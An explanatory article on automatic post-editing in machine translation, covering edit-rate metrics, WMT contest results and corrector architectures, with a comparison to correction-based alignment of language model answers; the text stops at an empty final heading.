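# What automatic post-editing in machine translation teaches about correcting language model outputs

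## What is automatic post-editing, and how does it resemble correcting a language model's answers?

Automatic post-editing (APE) is the correction of machine-translated text by a second, separate model. Translators use "post-editing" to mean correcting a machine's translation by hand before publication, and APE automates part of that work. In modern APE, the second model reads both the original text and the machine's translation, then writes a revised translation, without changing the system that produced the first one. Developers of large language models now do something similar when they train one model to revise another's answers. Translation researchers ran yearly public APE contests from 2015 to 2025, so there is a long record of results.

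### A worked example

*Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?* (Chollampatt, Tan and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of an English sentence translated into German. The source is "Will he send the gifts to the house?" The machine translation is "Die Geschenke in mein Haus schicken?", or roughly "Send the gifts to my house?" It omits "he" and the auxiliary verb that marks the future, and it changes "the house" to "my house". The corrected translation is "Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken?"

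The machine's version is the draft, and the system that produced it is the base system. The corrected version is the post-edit, made by a person unless otherwise noted. The second model, which learns to make such revisions, is the corrector, also called a post-editor in translation.

The usual measure of the distance between draft and post-edit is translation edit rate (TER), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined as the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another, divided by the length of the reference text:

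TER = number of edits ÷ number of words in the reference

An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or shifts a run of neighbouring words to another place. Every edit costs one, however long the run and however far it moves. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. With the post-edit as the reference, the German example works out like this:

| Draft | Post-edit | Edit |
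|---|---|---|
| – | Wird | insertion |
| – | er | insertion |
| Die | die | substitution (capital letter) |
| Geschenke | Geschenke | none |
| in | ins | substitution |
| mein | – | deletion |
| Haus | Haus | none |
| schicken | schicken | none |
| ? | ? | none |

That makes five edits against a post-edit of eight words, counting the question mark, so the TER is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. Ignoring capitals would leave four edits and a TER of 50%. Lower is better, zero means the two texts are identical, and a draft much longer than its reference can score above 100%. No shift reduces the count here. In longer sentences, the best set of shifts takes a lot of computation to find, so the software approximates it by repeatedly choosing the shift that saves the most other edits. It then computes the remaining insertions, deletions and substitutions exactly.

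The choice of reference strongly affects the edit rate. Snover and colleagues give the example of a fluent sentence that means nearly the same as its reference but has an edit rate of 31%, mostly because it says "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia" and puts "this week" elsewhere. They then asked annotators to correct the machine drafts with as few changes as would make them fluent and faithful, and used the results as references. The average edit rate of two Arabic–English systems fell from 49.6% to 33.5%, so much of the apparent error had been legitimate difference in wording. The APE contests therefore score against post-edits of the same draft rather than independent translations.

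### Triplets, black boxes and the baseline that does nothing

A corrector learns from triplets of a source text, a draft and a post-edit. *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) describes an English–Marathi contest that provided 18,000 triplets for training and 1,000 for development, with post-edits by native Marathi speakers. For the test, participants received 1,000 sources with their drafts, and the post-edits were withheld for scoring.

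Human post-editing is expensive, so the organisers also supplied two million synthetic triplets. They started with a collection of English sentences that already had Marathi translations. A translation system produced a draft translation of each English sentence, and the existing translation served as the post-edit, although nobody had corrected the draft. A triplet is synthetic here if no person corrected the draft and a program produced or substituted at least one of the parts.

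The contests assume a black-box base system, meaning that outsiders can see its outputs but can't change its weights or decoding (the search for the output words). Chatterjee (2019) explains in *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* that with a glass-box system, the corrector can also use internal records of which source word produced which output word, what the runner-up translations were, and how each component scored them. However, such a corrector is hard to move to a different base system.

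A black-box corrector has to improve on the do-nothing baseline, which is the score of the untouched drafts. In the German example the baseline is 62.5%, and a corrector is useful only if it scores lower. It can also score higher, by spoiling words that were right. Over-editing means changing parts of a draft that needed no change, whether the change does damage or merely swaps one good wording for another. To measure how often a corrector's edits help, the organisers compute its edit precision, the share of improved outputs among those it made measurably better or worse. If a corrector improves 60 sentences, worsens 40, and rewrites 50 more without changing their TER, its edit precision is 60%, because the last 50 are not counted.

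*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes four other measures that recur in this literature. BLEU measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes translations that are too short. chrF compares sequences of characters instead, so a word with the right stem but the wrong ending still earns some credit. COMET is a learned metric, a neural network trained on human ratings that takes the source, the translation and the reference as input and scores the translation. Quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a translation is, or marks its errors, without a reference.

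### Why correct a system from outside?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list four uses for automatic post-editing, including drawing on information that the base system lacked while decoding or analysing the text more deeply than decoding speed allows. Chatterjee's examples are a parser that checks the grammar of the output and a quality estimator that finds the errors.

Automatic post-editing can also repair the systematic errors of a system that its users cannot modify. A translation system generally gives the same output for the same input, so it repeats the same mistakes across documents, and somebody has to fix them every time. Small translation agencies often buy their drafts from a provider such as Google or Bing and cannot retrain the engine, so an automatic corrector is their only way to keep the same mistakes from recurring.

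The organisers also want to reduce professional translators' work by giving them better drafts. A corrector can also adapt a general-purpose system to the vocabulary and style of a particular field. Chatterjee reports commercial uses of this sort by the translation company Systran, which ran a post-editor on the output of its own rule-based engine, and by eBay, which used one for product titles on its foreign-language sites.

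Repairing a closed system is the only aim that strictly requires a separate corrector. An owner with access to the weights could pursue the other aims by changing the base system, although Systran evidently had that access and still built a corrector.

### From article selection to a yearly contest

The idea dates from 1994, when Knight and Chander, in *Automated Postediting of Documents*, proposed correcting modules separate from any particular translation system. One module could then serve many systems. It could also correct badly scanned pages or the English of non-native writers, since it wouldn't depend on where the text came from.

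They built a module that only chose between "a" and "the". Japanese has no articles, and Japanese–English systems had great trouble with this choice. The program learned decision trees from some 400,000 noun phrases in the *Wall Street Journal* and used the neighbouring words to pick an article. It was right 78% of the time. Always guessing "the" would have been right 67% of the time, and people who saw the same few words were right 83% to 88% of the time. The test removed the articles from newspaper text and had the program put them back, so it doesn't show how the module would have handled real machine output, where the words around the gap may also be wrong.

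Knight and Chander also sketched, but did not build, a more ambitious corrector. It would track a person's post-edits, identify recurring errors, and learn to fix them from pairs of raw and edited text. They hoped that translating bad English into good English would be easier than translating Japanese into good English.

The first statistical post-editor came thirteen years later. Simard, Goutte and Isabelle (2007), in *Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing*, used data from Job Bank, a Canadian government website that has to publish its job advertisements in both English and French. A commercial system based on dictionaries and grammar rules produced draft translations, which as many as 20 full-time post-editors then corrected. For English to French, Simard and colleagues trained Portage, a statistical translation system, to translate the commercial system's French into the post-editors'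 French, without using the English source. The training data contained fewer than half a million words. On advertisements outside that data, TER fell from 53.5% to 47.3% for English to French, and from 59.3% to 41.0% in the other direction. When they trained Portage on the same advertisements as an ordinary translator, its TER was 53.7% and 43.9%, so correcting the commercial system's drafts worked better than replacing the system.

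Since 2015 the main public record has come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT runs shared tasks, contests in which every team gets the same data and the organisers score all the outputs on the same unseen test. The first APE task was a sobering start. Chatterjee recounts that four teams submitted seven runs on English–Spanish news, after training on about 12,000 triplets with post-edits by crowd workers. The do-nothing baseline stood at 22.91% TER and the best run at 23.23%, so every run left the drafts further from the human post-edits than it had found them. A re-implementation of the 2007 post-editor scored 23.84%. (An overview table by Bhattacharyya and colleagues prints that last figure as the 2015 baseline, apparently by mistake.)

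APE was a separate task for nine rounds, through 2023, and became a subtask of quality estimation in 2024. WMT (2025) asked for corrections to a draft that came with quality scores and marked errors, and Lavie and colleagues ranked the entries mainly by how much they raised the COMET score. WMT (2026) has no correction task. Its evaluation contest instead has a new subtask in which systems must identify translations that contain no errors and can be released without further human work. Research on post-editing has continued outside the contest. *IndicQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026) combines the Indian-language data from the 2020 to 2024 rounds with an added English–Malayalam set in one benchmark of 126,754 instances.

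The base systems changed twice over these years. Statistical phrase-based systems, whose drafts the APE tasks used from 2015 to 2018, collect short phrase pairs from existing translations and build a new translation from the combination with the best score. Neural systems use a single network that reads the source sentence and writes the translation word by word. The APE tasks first used their drafts in 2018 and used no other kind from 2019 to 2023. Large language models came next. They learn from text of every sort, and translation is one of their many abilities. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 systems that teams submitted to the main translation contest in 2025 used a large language model, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. That year's correction subtask took its drafts from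 the same contest.

### From translations to answers

Aligning a language model means getting it to behave as its developers and users want, for instance to tell the truth and to refuse to help with a crime. Developers usually do this with further training, which changes the model's weights. Correction-based alignment instead revises answers the model has already generated, to make them more helpful, truthful or harmless.

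Suppose somebody asks a language model how to clean a bathroom drain, and the answer recommends bleach followed by ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. A corrector reads the question and the answer, takes out the ammonia, adds a warning and leaves the rest alone. Aligner, a model trained to rewrite the answers of other language models, is a corrector of this type. The parts match those of a translation set-up one for one:

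| Automatic post-editing | Correction-based alignment |
|---|---|
| Source text | Prompt |
| Draft translation | Answer |
| Post-edit | Corrected answer |
| Translation system | Language model |

The other terms of automatic post-editing also apply to language models. A triplet becomes a prompt, an answer and a corrected answer. A language model that customers can reach only through a paid interface is a black box in the same sense as a bought-in translation engine. The do-nothing baseline is the score of the model's answers before any correction. The tools have also begun to overlap. In the 2023 APE task, a team from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as its post-editor, prompting the model instead of training it.

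The resemblance is looser in one respect, because a source sentence determines most of what a correct translation has to say, while a prompt determines much less of its answer. Anyone who can read "the house" in the English can see that "mein Haus" is wrong. The question about the drain contains nothing about what bleach does to ammonia, so a corrector that doesn't already know this can't learn it from the question.

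## How does a learned post-editor work?

The errors a post-editor can repair depend first on its input. The first statistical post-editor received only the draft translation. Later ones also received the source text, and their designers then looked for ways to train them on the few thousand human corrections that most projects have.

### Treating the draft as a foreign language

Simard and colleagues used the translation system Portage as their post-editor. It first aligned the words of each draft with those of its post-edit and collected the matching phrases. A replacement that the post-editors usually made got a high probability, and a phrase they usually left alone was paired with itself. To choose among possible corrections of a new draft, Portage weighed these probabilities against word order, length and how often the resulting word sequences occur in French. The software and its settings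 were the same as for ordinary translation.

This design needs little data, because the draft already contains most of the finished text. For French to English, about 25,000 words of advertisements were enough for the post-editor to improve on the commercial system. When used as a translator instead, Portage needed about 100,000 words to beat that system.

Simard and colleagues also used one copy of Portage to post-edit the translations of another. When both copies were trained on the same job advertisements, post-editing did not change TER in either translation direction. When the translating copy was trained on Canadian parliamentary debates instead, post-editing cut TER from 76.9% to 64.6% into French and from 80.1% to 57.7% into English. Both scores were still worse than those of a single Portage trained on the advertisements. The post-editor evidently contributed knowledge of how job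 advertisements are written, which did not help when the translator already had it.

The post-editor's main weakness is that it has no access to the source. In the German example, "in mein Haus" is good German, and nothing in the draft shows that the English had "the house", or that it had a "he" at all. A draft-only corrector can change "mein" only if the base system makes this mistake so often that the change is probably right wherever the word appears. Simard and colleagues give the extreme case of a translation system that deletes every word missing from its dictionary. No later stage can recover those words from the draft, and Simard and colleagues proposed giving the post-editor the source as well.

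### Adding the source

One early remedy kept the phrase-based software but changed its input. In 2011 Béchara and colleagues used an alignment program to match each draft word with a source word, joined the two into one unit, such as "Haus" with "house", and had the corrector translate these units into post-edited text. The results improved but depended heavily on the quality of the alignments. Chatterjee points out that modelling the two inputs together also makes the data sparser, because any particular pair of words appears less often than either word alone.

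Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2016), in *Log-linear Combinations of Monolingual and Bilingual Neural Machine Translation Models*, got around this with neural networks. In each network, an encoder turns the input into one list of numbers per word, and a decoder writes the output one word at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism determines how much each input word counts. They trained one network to turn drafts into post-edits and another, an ordinary translator, to turn English sources into post-edits. Both networks wrote German from the same vocabulary, so a program could run them together and combine their scores for every candidate word.

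Write *s* for the source, *m* for the draft and *t* for the post-edit. A log-linear combination then looks like this:

score(t) = λ₁ log P(t | m) + λ₂ log P(t | s) + λ₃ f(t, m)

The first term is the draft-reading network's probability for the post-edit, and the second is the source-reading network's. The function *f* is any further feature, here a penalty on words not in the draft. The weights λ determine how much each term counts, and an automatic procedure sets them to minimize TER on a development set. With one network of each kind, the weights were about 0.8 for the draft and 0.2 for the source.

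Some invented probabilities show the effect. Suppose the decoder has written "Wird er die Geschenke" and must choose between "in", as in the draft, and "ins", which means "into the". The draft-reading network gives "in" a probability of 0.6 and "ins" 0.3. The source-reading network, whose source text has "to the house", gives "in" 0.02 and "ins" 0.8. Leaving the penalty aside, "in" scores 0.8 × log 0.6 + 0.2 × log 0.02 = –1.19, and "ins" scores 0.8 × log 0.3 + 0.2 × log 0.8 = –1.01. The correct word, "ins", scores higher even though the draft-reading network has four times the weight and gave "in" the higher probability.

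On the development set, the untouched drafts had a TER of 25.14%. Four draft-reading networks together lowered it to 23.23%, while four source-reading networks reached only 31.42%, far worse than the untouched drafts. Combining all eight lowered TER to 22.38%, so the source-reading networks supplied something the drafts lacked, even though they translated much worse than the base system. Adding the penalty lowered TER to 21.46%. These figures slightly overstate the combination's benefit because its weights were tuned on the same sentences, but results on the unseen test set were similar. The full system cut TER from 24.76% to 21.52% on that set, compared with 23.06% for the draft-reading networks alone and 23.92% for the best rival team.

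### One network for both texts

In the 2016 system neither network could take account of the other's input. The weights were also fixed, so the source counted for as much in a word that the base system had translated perfectly as in one that it had left out. A single network that reads both texts can learn when to copy the draft and when to go back to the source. Its probability for a whole post-edit is the product of its probabilities for the individual words:

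P(t | s, m) = P(t₁ | s, m) × P(t₂ | t₁, s, m) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, s, m)

Every factor depends on the source, the draft and the words already written.

Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2018), in *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task*, built such a network from the Transformer, a design that relies on attention throughout and is now the basis of large language models. It had two encoders, one for the source and one for the draft, and each layer of the decoder attended first to one encoder and then to the other. The encoders shared all their weights, although one processed English and the other German. In an older network of theirs, sharing weights had lowered TER from 19.82% to 19.44% on one test set and made almost no difference on another.

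On the 2016 test set, a single dual-source Transformer reached a TER of 18.92%, compared with 19.21% and 19.32% for the previous year's two best systems, which each combined several networks. In *Multi-source Transformer for Automatic Post-Editing*, Tebbifakhr, Agrawal and colleagues presented a similar network as a much simpler alternative to the leading systems, which trained several models and then re-ranked their candidate outputs in a separate step.

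These networks needed millions of synthetic triplets. A dual-source Transformer trained on only the 23,000 human-corrected triplets of the 2018 contest made the drafts worse, raising their TER from 24.24% to 28.00%. Correia and Martins (2019) report this result in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Automatic Post-Editing with Transfer Learning*. They removed most of the need for synthetic triplets by starting from BERT, a network that Google had already trained to fill in missing words. The version they used was trained on 104 languages, so it had a good deal of knowledge of both English and German before training on any corrections.

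BERT can take two sentences at once, with a label on each word to show which sentence it belongs to. Correia and Martins put the source in the first slot and the draft in the second, so one encoder replaced two. Using BERT as the decoder was harder, because BERT isn't designed to generate text. They hid the words to the right of the current position so that it could generate from left to right. They also added a part that BERT lacks, which attends to the encoder's output. When that part started with random weights, the BERT decoder scored 20.83% TER on the development set, slightly worse than the 20.33% of a decoder with no prior training. Copying the weights from BERT's existing attention layers lowered TER to 18.91%, and sharing attention weights between the encoder and decoder lowered it to 18.44%.

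This model trained for three hours and twenty minutes on one graphics card, using only the 23,000 human triplets, and cut the TER of the 2018 test drafts from 24.24% to 19.34%. Adding about eight million synthetic triplets still helped, and a combination of four models trained this way reached 17.15%, compared with 18.00% for the winner of the 2018 contest. Chollampatt and colleagues based their experiments on the same architecture.

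### Predicting edits instead of sentences

All the designs so far write out the whole sentence again, including the parts that were already right. Bérard, Besacier and Pietquin (2017), in *LIG-CRIStAL System for the WMT17 Automatic Post-Editing Task*, argued that post-editing should be closer to spelling correction than to translation. Their model moves through the draft from left to right and outputs operations. It can keep the current word, delete it, insert a new word before it, or stop. The German example takes twelve steps:

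| Step | Current draft word | Operation | Text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Die | insert "Wird" | Wird |
| 2 | Die | insert "er" | Wird er |
| 3 | Die | insert "die" | Wird er die |
| 4 | Die | delete | Wird er die |
| 5 | Geschenke | keep | Wird er die Geschenke |
| 6 | in | insert "ins" | Wird er die Geschenke ins |
| 7 | in | delete | Wird er die Geschenke ins |
| 8 | mein | delete | Wird er die Geschenke ins |
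| 9 | Haus | keep | Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus |
| 10 | schicken | keep | Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken |
| 11 | ? | keep | Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken? |
| 12 | – | stop | Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken? |

This example has seven insertions and deletions but only five TER edits, because TER counts a substitution as one edit rather than a deletion and an insertion. For training, a program compares each draft with its post-edit and computes the shortest sequence of insertions and deletions that turns the draft into the post-edit.

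Because most words in a draft are right, "keep" is by far the commonest operation in the training data, and models of this kind tended to keep nearly everything. Vu and Haffari (2018), in *Automatic Post-Editing of Machine Translation*, traced part of the trouble to the order of events. The earlier model predicted the whole sequence of operations before anything carried them out. Theirs, a "neural programmer-interpreter", carries out each operation at once and takes the partly edited sentence into account when it predicts the next. If *z* is the sequence of operations, the joint probability of the operations and the post-edit is

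P(z, t | m, s) = ∏ᵢ P(zᵢ | text so far, m, s) × P(output word | current draft word, zᵢ)

The second factor is 1 if the output word follows from the operation and 0 if it doesn't, so the model learns only the first factor. Different sequences of operations can produce the same post-edit. For instance, deleting "Die" before or after inserting "Wird" gives the same sentence. The probability of the post-edit alone is therefore the sum of this product over every sequence that leads to it.

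The part of the network that reads the partly edited text can also learn from ordinary German, which is plentiful, and Vu and Haffari first trained it on about 170,000 German sentences. With 23,000 human triplets, the new model changed 952 sentences in the 2017 test set, and 61.2% of those changes brought the sentence closer to the human post-edit. Their version of the earlier design changed 897 sentences and brought 55.9% of them closer. The new model lowered TER from 24.48% for the untouched drafts to 22.84%. A network of similar size that rewrote the whole sentence from the source and draft had a TER of 39.86%, and one that read only the draft had 60.06%.

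With very little data, predicting edits is much safer than rewriting, because a model that has learned almost nothing can still keep every word, while a rewriting model must first learn to reproduce the whole sentence. But Correia and Martins's BERT model, which rewrites whole sentences, reached 19.03% on the same test set with the same number of human triplets. Prior training on large amounts of text evidently helped more than switching to edit operations.

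The Levenshtein Transformer, which Gu, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Levenshtein Transformer*, named after the mathematician who defined an edit distance, edits the whole sentence at once instead of moving through it word by word. Each round has three stages. The model first marks every word to keep or delete. It then predicts how many empty slots to open in each gap, and finally fills all the slots. The German example could go through in one round:

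1. Delete "Die", "in" and "mein", which leaves "Geschenke Haus schicken?"
2. Open three slots before "Geschenke" and one before "Haus".
3. Fill the slots with "Wird", "er", "die" and "ins".

Because the model fills the slots at the same time, neighbouring words can clash. In a Japanese translation from Gu and colleagues, the first round produced the words for "liquid" and "helium" twice each, and the second removed the duplicates. The rounds continue until nothing changes or the model reaches a fixed limit. Given an empty draft, the same model works as an ordinary translator, so Gu and colleagues could test whether learning to translate is enough to make a good corrector.

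Training only on translation was not enough for real post-editing data. On phrase-based English–German drafts with a TER of 24.5%, a Levenshtein Transformer trained only to translate made the drafts worse, raising TER to 28.7%. A version trained only on post-editing data lowered it to 21.9%, and training the translator further on post-edits lowered it to 19.2%. Gu and colleagues explain that human translators normally fix only a few spots. A model has to learn from their corrections which differences from its own preferred translation they would leave alone. Because the model can refine any given text, *Incorporating Terminology Constraints in Automatic Post-Editing* (2020) later adapted the same design to make corrections respect required terms.

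### Prompting a language model

A large language model can post-edit without training on any triplets, because a written instruction is enough. Raunak, Sharaf and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing*, tried this at Microsoft with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model and now long superseded. They took drafts from Microsoft Translator and told GPT-4 to act as an expert post-editor. The prompt listed twelve kinds of fault to look for, such as untranslated words and altered numbers. In one version GPT-4 first listed its proposed improvements and then wrote the new translation. In another it wrote the new translation directly. (A third version had it mark errors by category first, with no benefit to quality.)

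These are the scores on one version of COMET, where higher is better:

| | German–English | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched drafts | 84.68 | 80.35 | 86.78 | 86.11 |
| Best WMT 2022 system | 85.04 | 81.02 | 87.21 | 86.69 |
| GPT-4 translating from scratch | 85.26 | 82.49 | 86.80 | 86.51 |
| GPT-4 post-editing, with list | 85.28 | 82.20 | 87.13 | 86.43 |
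| GPT-4 post-editing, no list | 85.41 | 82.79 | 87.37 | 87.53 |

Direct post-editing gave the best score for every language pair. It is less clear how much of the gain came from correction, since GPT-4 was itself a strong translator. For Chinese–English, direct post-editing raised the score by 2.44 points, but translating from scratch with GPT-4 would have raised it by 2.14. English–German is better evidence for post-editing, because GPT-4's own translations were no better than the drafts, while its revisions beat both. Raunak and colleagues did not have people rate overall quality, and they could not rule out that GPT-4 had been trained on the test sentences.

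GPT-3.5, the cheaper model of the time, lowered the English–German score from 86.78 to 84.55. The scores printed for GPT-3.5 are identical for the other three pairs, apparently through a copying error. GPT-4 also lowered scores in some languages. With the list of edits, it raised Hausa–English from 73.26 to 77.83 but lowered English–Icelandic from 84.25 to 83.47.

Listing the edits kept the result closer to the draft. For Chinese–English, the edit rate between draft and revision was 22.0% with the list and 34.9% without. For English–Chinese, the revisions written without a list were closer to GPT-4's own translation than to the draft. A user who wants light corrections may therefore prefer the list, despite some loss in measured quality.

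Raunak and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4 altered the passages that human annotators had marked as major errors. In translations by systems from 2022, it altered 61% of these passages for English–German, 71% for Chinese–English and 53% for English–Russian. This measure counts any change as a success, whether or not it repairs the error. In translations by five English–German systems from 2020, GPT-3.5 altered 70% to 73% of the marked passages and GPT-4 only 53% to 57%, so a high figure may just mean that a model rewrites more.

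The lists of proposed edits were unreliable. Bilingual annotators compared them with the final text in 100 samples each for English–German and German–English. GPT-4 made the edits it proposed far more often than GPT-3.5 did, but not always. For a German phrase about table tops, it proposed adding "a" before "diameter" and then wrote "tabletop diameters". In another case it proposed a comma but didn't add it. GPT-3.5 labeled "Briefkasten" a mistranslation of "mailbox", although it is correct, and then used the same word in its own version. Comparing the draft with the final text is therefore a more reliable way to find out what a corrector changed.

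### Does the rest of the document help?

Nearly all of these post-editors work on one sentence or short passage at a time. Human post-editors can look at the rest of the document, for instance to check whether two speakers address each other formally. Language models can now take in whole documents too. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, January 2026) tested whether seeing the whole document improves their corrections.

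Kim and Kim used 7,974 English–Korean segments from 59 documents. Korean is a demanding test because it often drops pronouns and marks politeness in the grammar. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, along with two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen2.5-32B and LLaMA3-8B. They included LLaMA3-8B for contrast, since it had no official support for Korean and could process much less text at once. Each model corrected every segment twice, once with only the segment's source and draft, and once with the whole source document and its draft translation added at the end of the prompt. When the documents came first, the models often strayed from the task and sometimes copied out the entire document.

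Three professional translators ranked five versions of 886 segments, with GPT-4o-mini as the post-editor. Lower ranks are better:

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the document | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini without the document | 2.39 |
| Human post-edit | 2.58 |
| Independent human translation | 3.32 |
| Untouched draft | 4.49 |

A difference between two versions had to exceed 0.19 to be statistically significant. The apparent benefit of including the document was 0.17, just below that threshold. The gap between the human post-edits and GPT-4o-mini with the document was well above it, so the translators preferred the machine's corrections to the human ones.

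The document did sometimes help. For the line "What did you plan on using this time?", GPT-4o-mini without context wrote the Korean for "planning to do", in a formal tone. With the document, it wrote "planning to use" and matched the casual tone of the surrounding text. But the overall gain was small and uncertain, and adding the document increased the average combined length of prompt and answer from 284 tokens (words or pieces of words) to almost 15,700. The cost rose about 44-fold, and the waiting time doubled from 1.8 to 3.6 seconds. Qwen, running on a laptop-class processor, slowed from 43 seconds per segment to almost six minutes.

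The extra context made the two open models' edits worse. The unedited drafts had a COMET score of 0.85 against the human post-edits. LLaMA3-8B scored 0.82 without the document and 0.61 with it, and Qwen's score fell from 0.80 to 0.77. In one case the source was a six-word headline, "A final push for female equality". With the document, the model wrote two full sentences about the World Bank's plans, taken from elsewhere in the article.

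All four models date from 2024, and later models may use a document better. Kim and Kim tested only one language pair and supplied context in the crudest way, by pasting in everything. They suggest selecting only the relevant passages.

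## Did post-editing keep helping as translation systems improved?

Post-editing kept helping when the drafts were poor, but it did little for good drafts and sometimes made them worse. The table below shows the best official run in each APE contest from 2015 to 2024. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compiled the figures up to 2023, and *Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2024) supplies the last two rows. The final column divides the reduction in TER by the baseline to give the share of the drafts' measured error that the best corrector removed. A minus sign means that the corrector added error.

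| Year | Languages | Subject | Base system | Baseline TER | Change by best run | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | English–Spanish | news | phrase-based | 22.91 | +0.31 | –1% |
| 2016 | English–German | IT | phrase-based | 24.76 | –3.24 | 13% |
| 2017 | English–German | IT | phrase-based | 24.48 | –4.88 | 20% |
| 2017 | German–English | medical | phrase-based | 15.55 | –0.26 | 2% |
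| 2018 | English–German | IT | phrase-based | 24.24 | –6.24 | 26% |
| 2018 | English–German | IT | neural | 16.84 | –0.38 | 2% |
| 2019 | English–German | IT | neural | 16.84 | –0.78 | 5% |
| 2019 | English–Russian | IT | neural | 16.16 | +0.43 | –3% |
| 2020 | English–German | Wikipedia | neural | 31.56 | –11.35 | 36% |
| 2020 | English–Chinese | Wikipedia | neural | 59.49 | –12.13 | 20% |
| 2021 | English–German | Wikipedia | neural | 18.05 | –0.77 | 4% |
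| 2022 | English–Marathi | health, tourism, news | neural | 20.28 | –3.49 | 17% |
| 2023 | English–Marathi | health, tourism, news | neural | 26.60 | +1.13 | –4% |
| 2024 | English–Hindi | health, tourism, news | neural | 46.36 | –19.29 | 42% |
| 2024 | English–Tamil | health, tourism, news | neural | 24.71 | –0.47 | 2% |

The 2015 row uses the baseline from the original results, not the misprinted one. Comparisons between rows need some care because TER behaves differently across languages and the number of teams varied. For example, seven teams worked on German in 2019, but only two entered on time for Marathi in 2023.

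### Good drafts are hard to improve

The closest comparison comes from the 2018 contest, which had two sets of English–German drafts on information technology, one from a phrase-based system and one from a neural system. The best corrector removed 26% of the error in the phrase-based drafts and 2% in the neural ones.

The correctors improved during this period. From 2016 to 2018, the baseline for the phrase-based German drafts barely changed, while the best gain rose from 3.24 points to 4.88 and then 6.24. Similar progress on neural drafts brought much smaller gains. The 2019 contest reused the neural test set from 2018, and *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Negri and Turchi, 2019) reports that four of the seven teams beat the previous year's winner, but the best gain was only 0.78 points. On the English–Russian drafts, which were slightly better to begin with,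 two teams submitted two runs each, and all four made TER worse.

These results seem to depend more on the quality of the drafts than on the use of neural translation. Good phrase-based drafts were just as hard to improve. The German–English medical drafts of 2017 came from a phrase-based system and had a TER of 15.55%, and the best corrector reduced that by only 2% in relative terms. Poor neural drafts, on the other hand, were easy to improve.

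### Large gains on poor neural drafts

In 2020 the organisers switched from software texts to Wikipedia articles and stopped adapting the base systems to the subject. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues, 2020) describes two generic neural systems, each trained on about 23 million public sentence pairs. The German drafts had almost twice the TER of the previous year's, and the Chinese drafts were further from their post-edits than any others in the record.

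Nearly every team improved these drafts. For German, ten of the eleven runs beat the baseline, and the best lowered TER from 31.56% to 20.21%. Professional linguists also rated the translations from 0 to 100 against the English source. The German drafts averaged 71.5, the winner's main run 82.2 and the human post-edits 83.5. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but Chatterjee and colleagues warn against reading this as human parity, since the sample was small and each sentence got only one rating. For Chinese, the drafts averaged 74.0, the winner 77.2 and the human post-edits 86.3.

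The winner in both languages, a team led by Huawei, gave its post-editor a Google Translate version of each sentence in addition to the source and the draft. The post-editor could therefore borrow from another full translation where the draft was poor, instead of repairing the draft. The next team's best run reached 26.99% for German and 54.92% for Chinese. Both scores are 4.57 points better than the baseline, a reduction in error of 14% in German and 8% in Chinese, compared with 36% and 20% for Huawei's team. Huawei's system also differed from its rivals in other ways, so Google's translations may not account for the whole margin.

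For Chinese, the linguists rated the two runs almost equally, giving Huawei's main run 77.2 and the second team's 77.0, despite a TER difference of more than seven points. The gap in their ratings was wider for German, where they gave Huawei 82.2 and the next best 77.3.

A year later the contest used German Wikipedia text again, but the drafts were much better, with a TER of 18.05%. The best gain fell from 11.35 points to 0.77.

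### Two years in which nobody beat the baseline

The 2015 and 2023 contests are harder to explain. No official run beat the baseline in either year, even though the drafts had TERs of about 23% and 27%, similar to those of the drafts that correctors improved a good deal in 2016, 2017 and 2018.

Weak correctors were probably part of the reason post-editing helped so little in 2015. *Why Predicting Post-Edition is so Hard?* (Wisniewski, Pécheux and Yvon, 2015) describes two entries from the French laboratory LIMSI. One treated post-editing as translation and the other applied simple rules, and neither improved the drafts. Without Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz's combination of neural networks, the best gain in 2016 would have been only 0.84 points, much closer to the 2015 results. The language and subject also changed between the two contests, so the better corrector may not fully explain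 the improvement.

In the 2023 contest, teams corrected English–Marathi drafts from the same three subject areas as in 2022, with the same training data. The new drafts had a worse TER, 26.60% compared with 20.28%, which should have made them easier to improve. But the best official run raised TER by 1.13 points, whereas the 2022 winner had lowered it by 3.49.

Only two teams submitted official entries by the deadline, and neither beat the baseline. Korea University trained a multilingual translation model on filtered post-editing data and reached an error rate of 27.73%. The other team prompted GPT-3.5 and got 54.59% at best. A team from Huawei and Xiamen University submitted two months late and did beat the baseline, with 25.74%, but this removed only 3% of the error.

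It is also unclear whether the best official run harmed the drafts. Four professional translators gave its output an average of 66.56 out of 100 and the untouched drafts 65.86, a difference that was not significant. The human post-edits scored 83.76, so the drafts could still have been improved a lot.

### Hindi and Tamil in 2024

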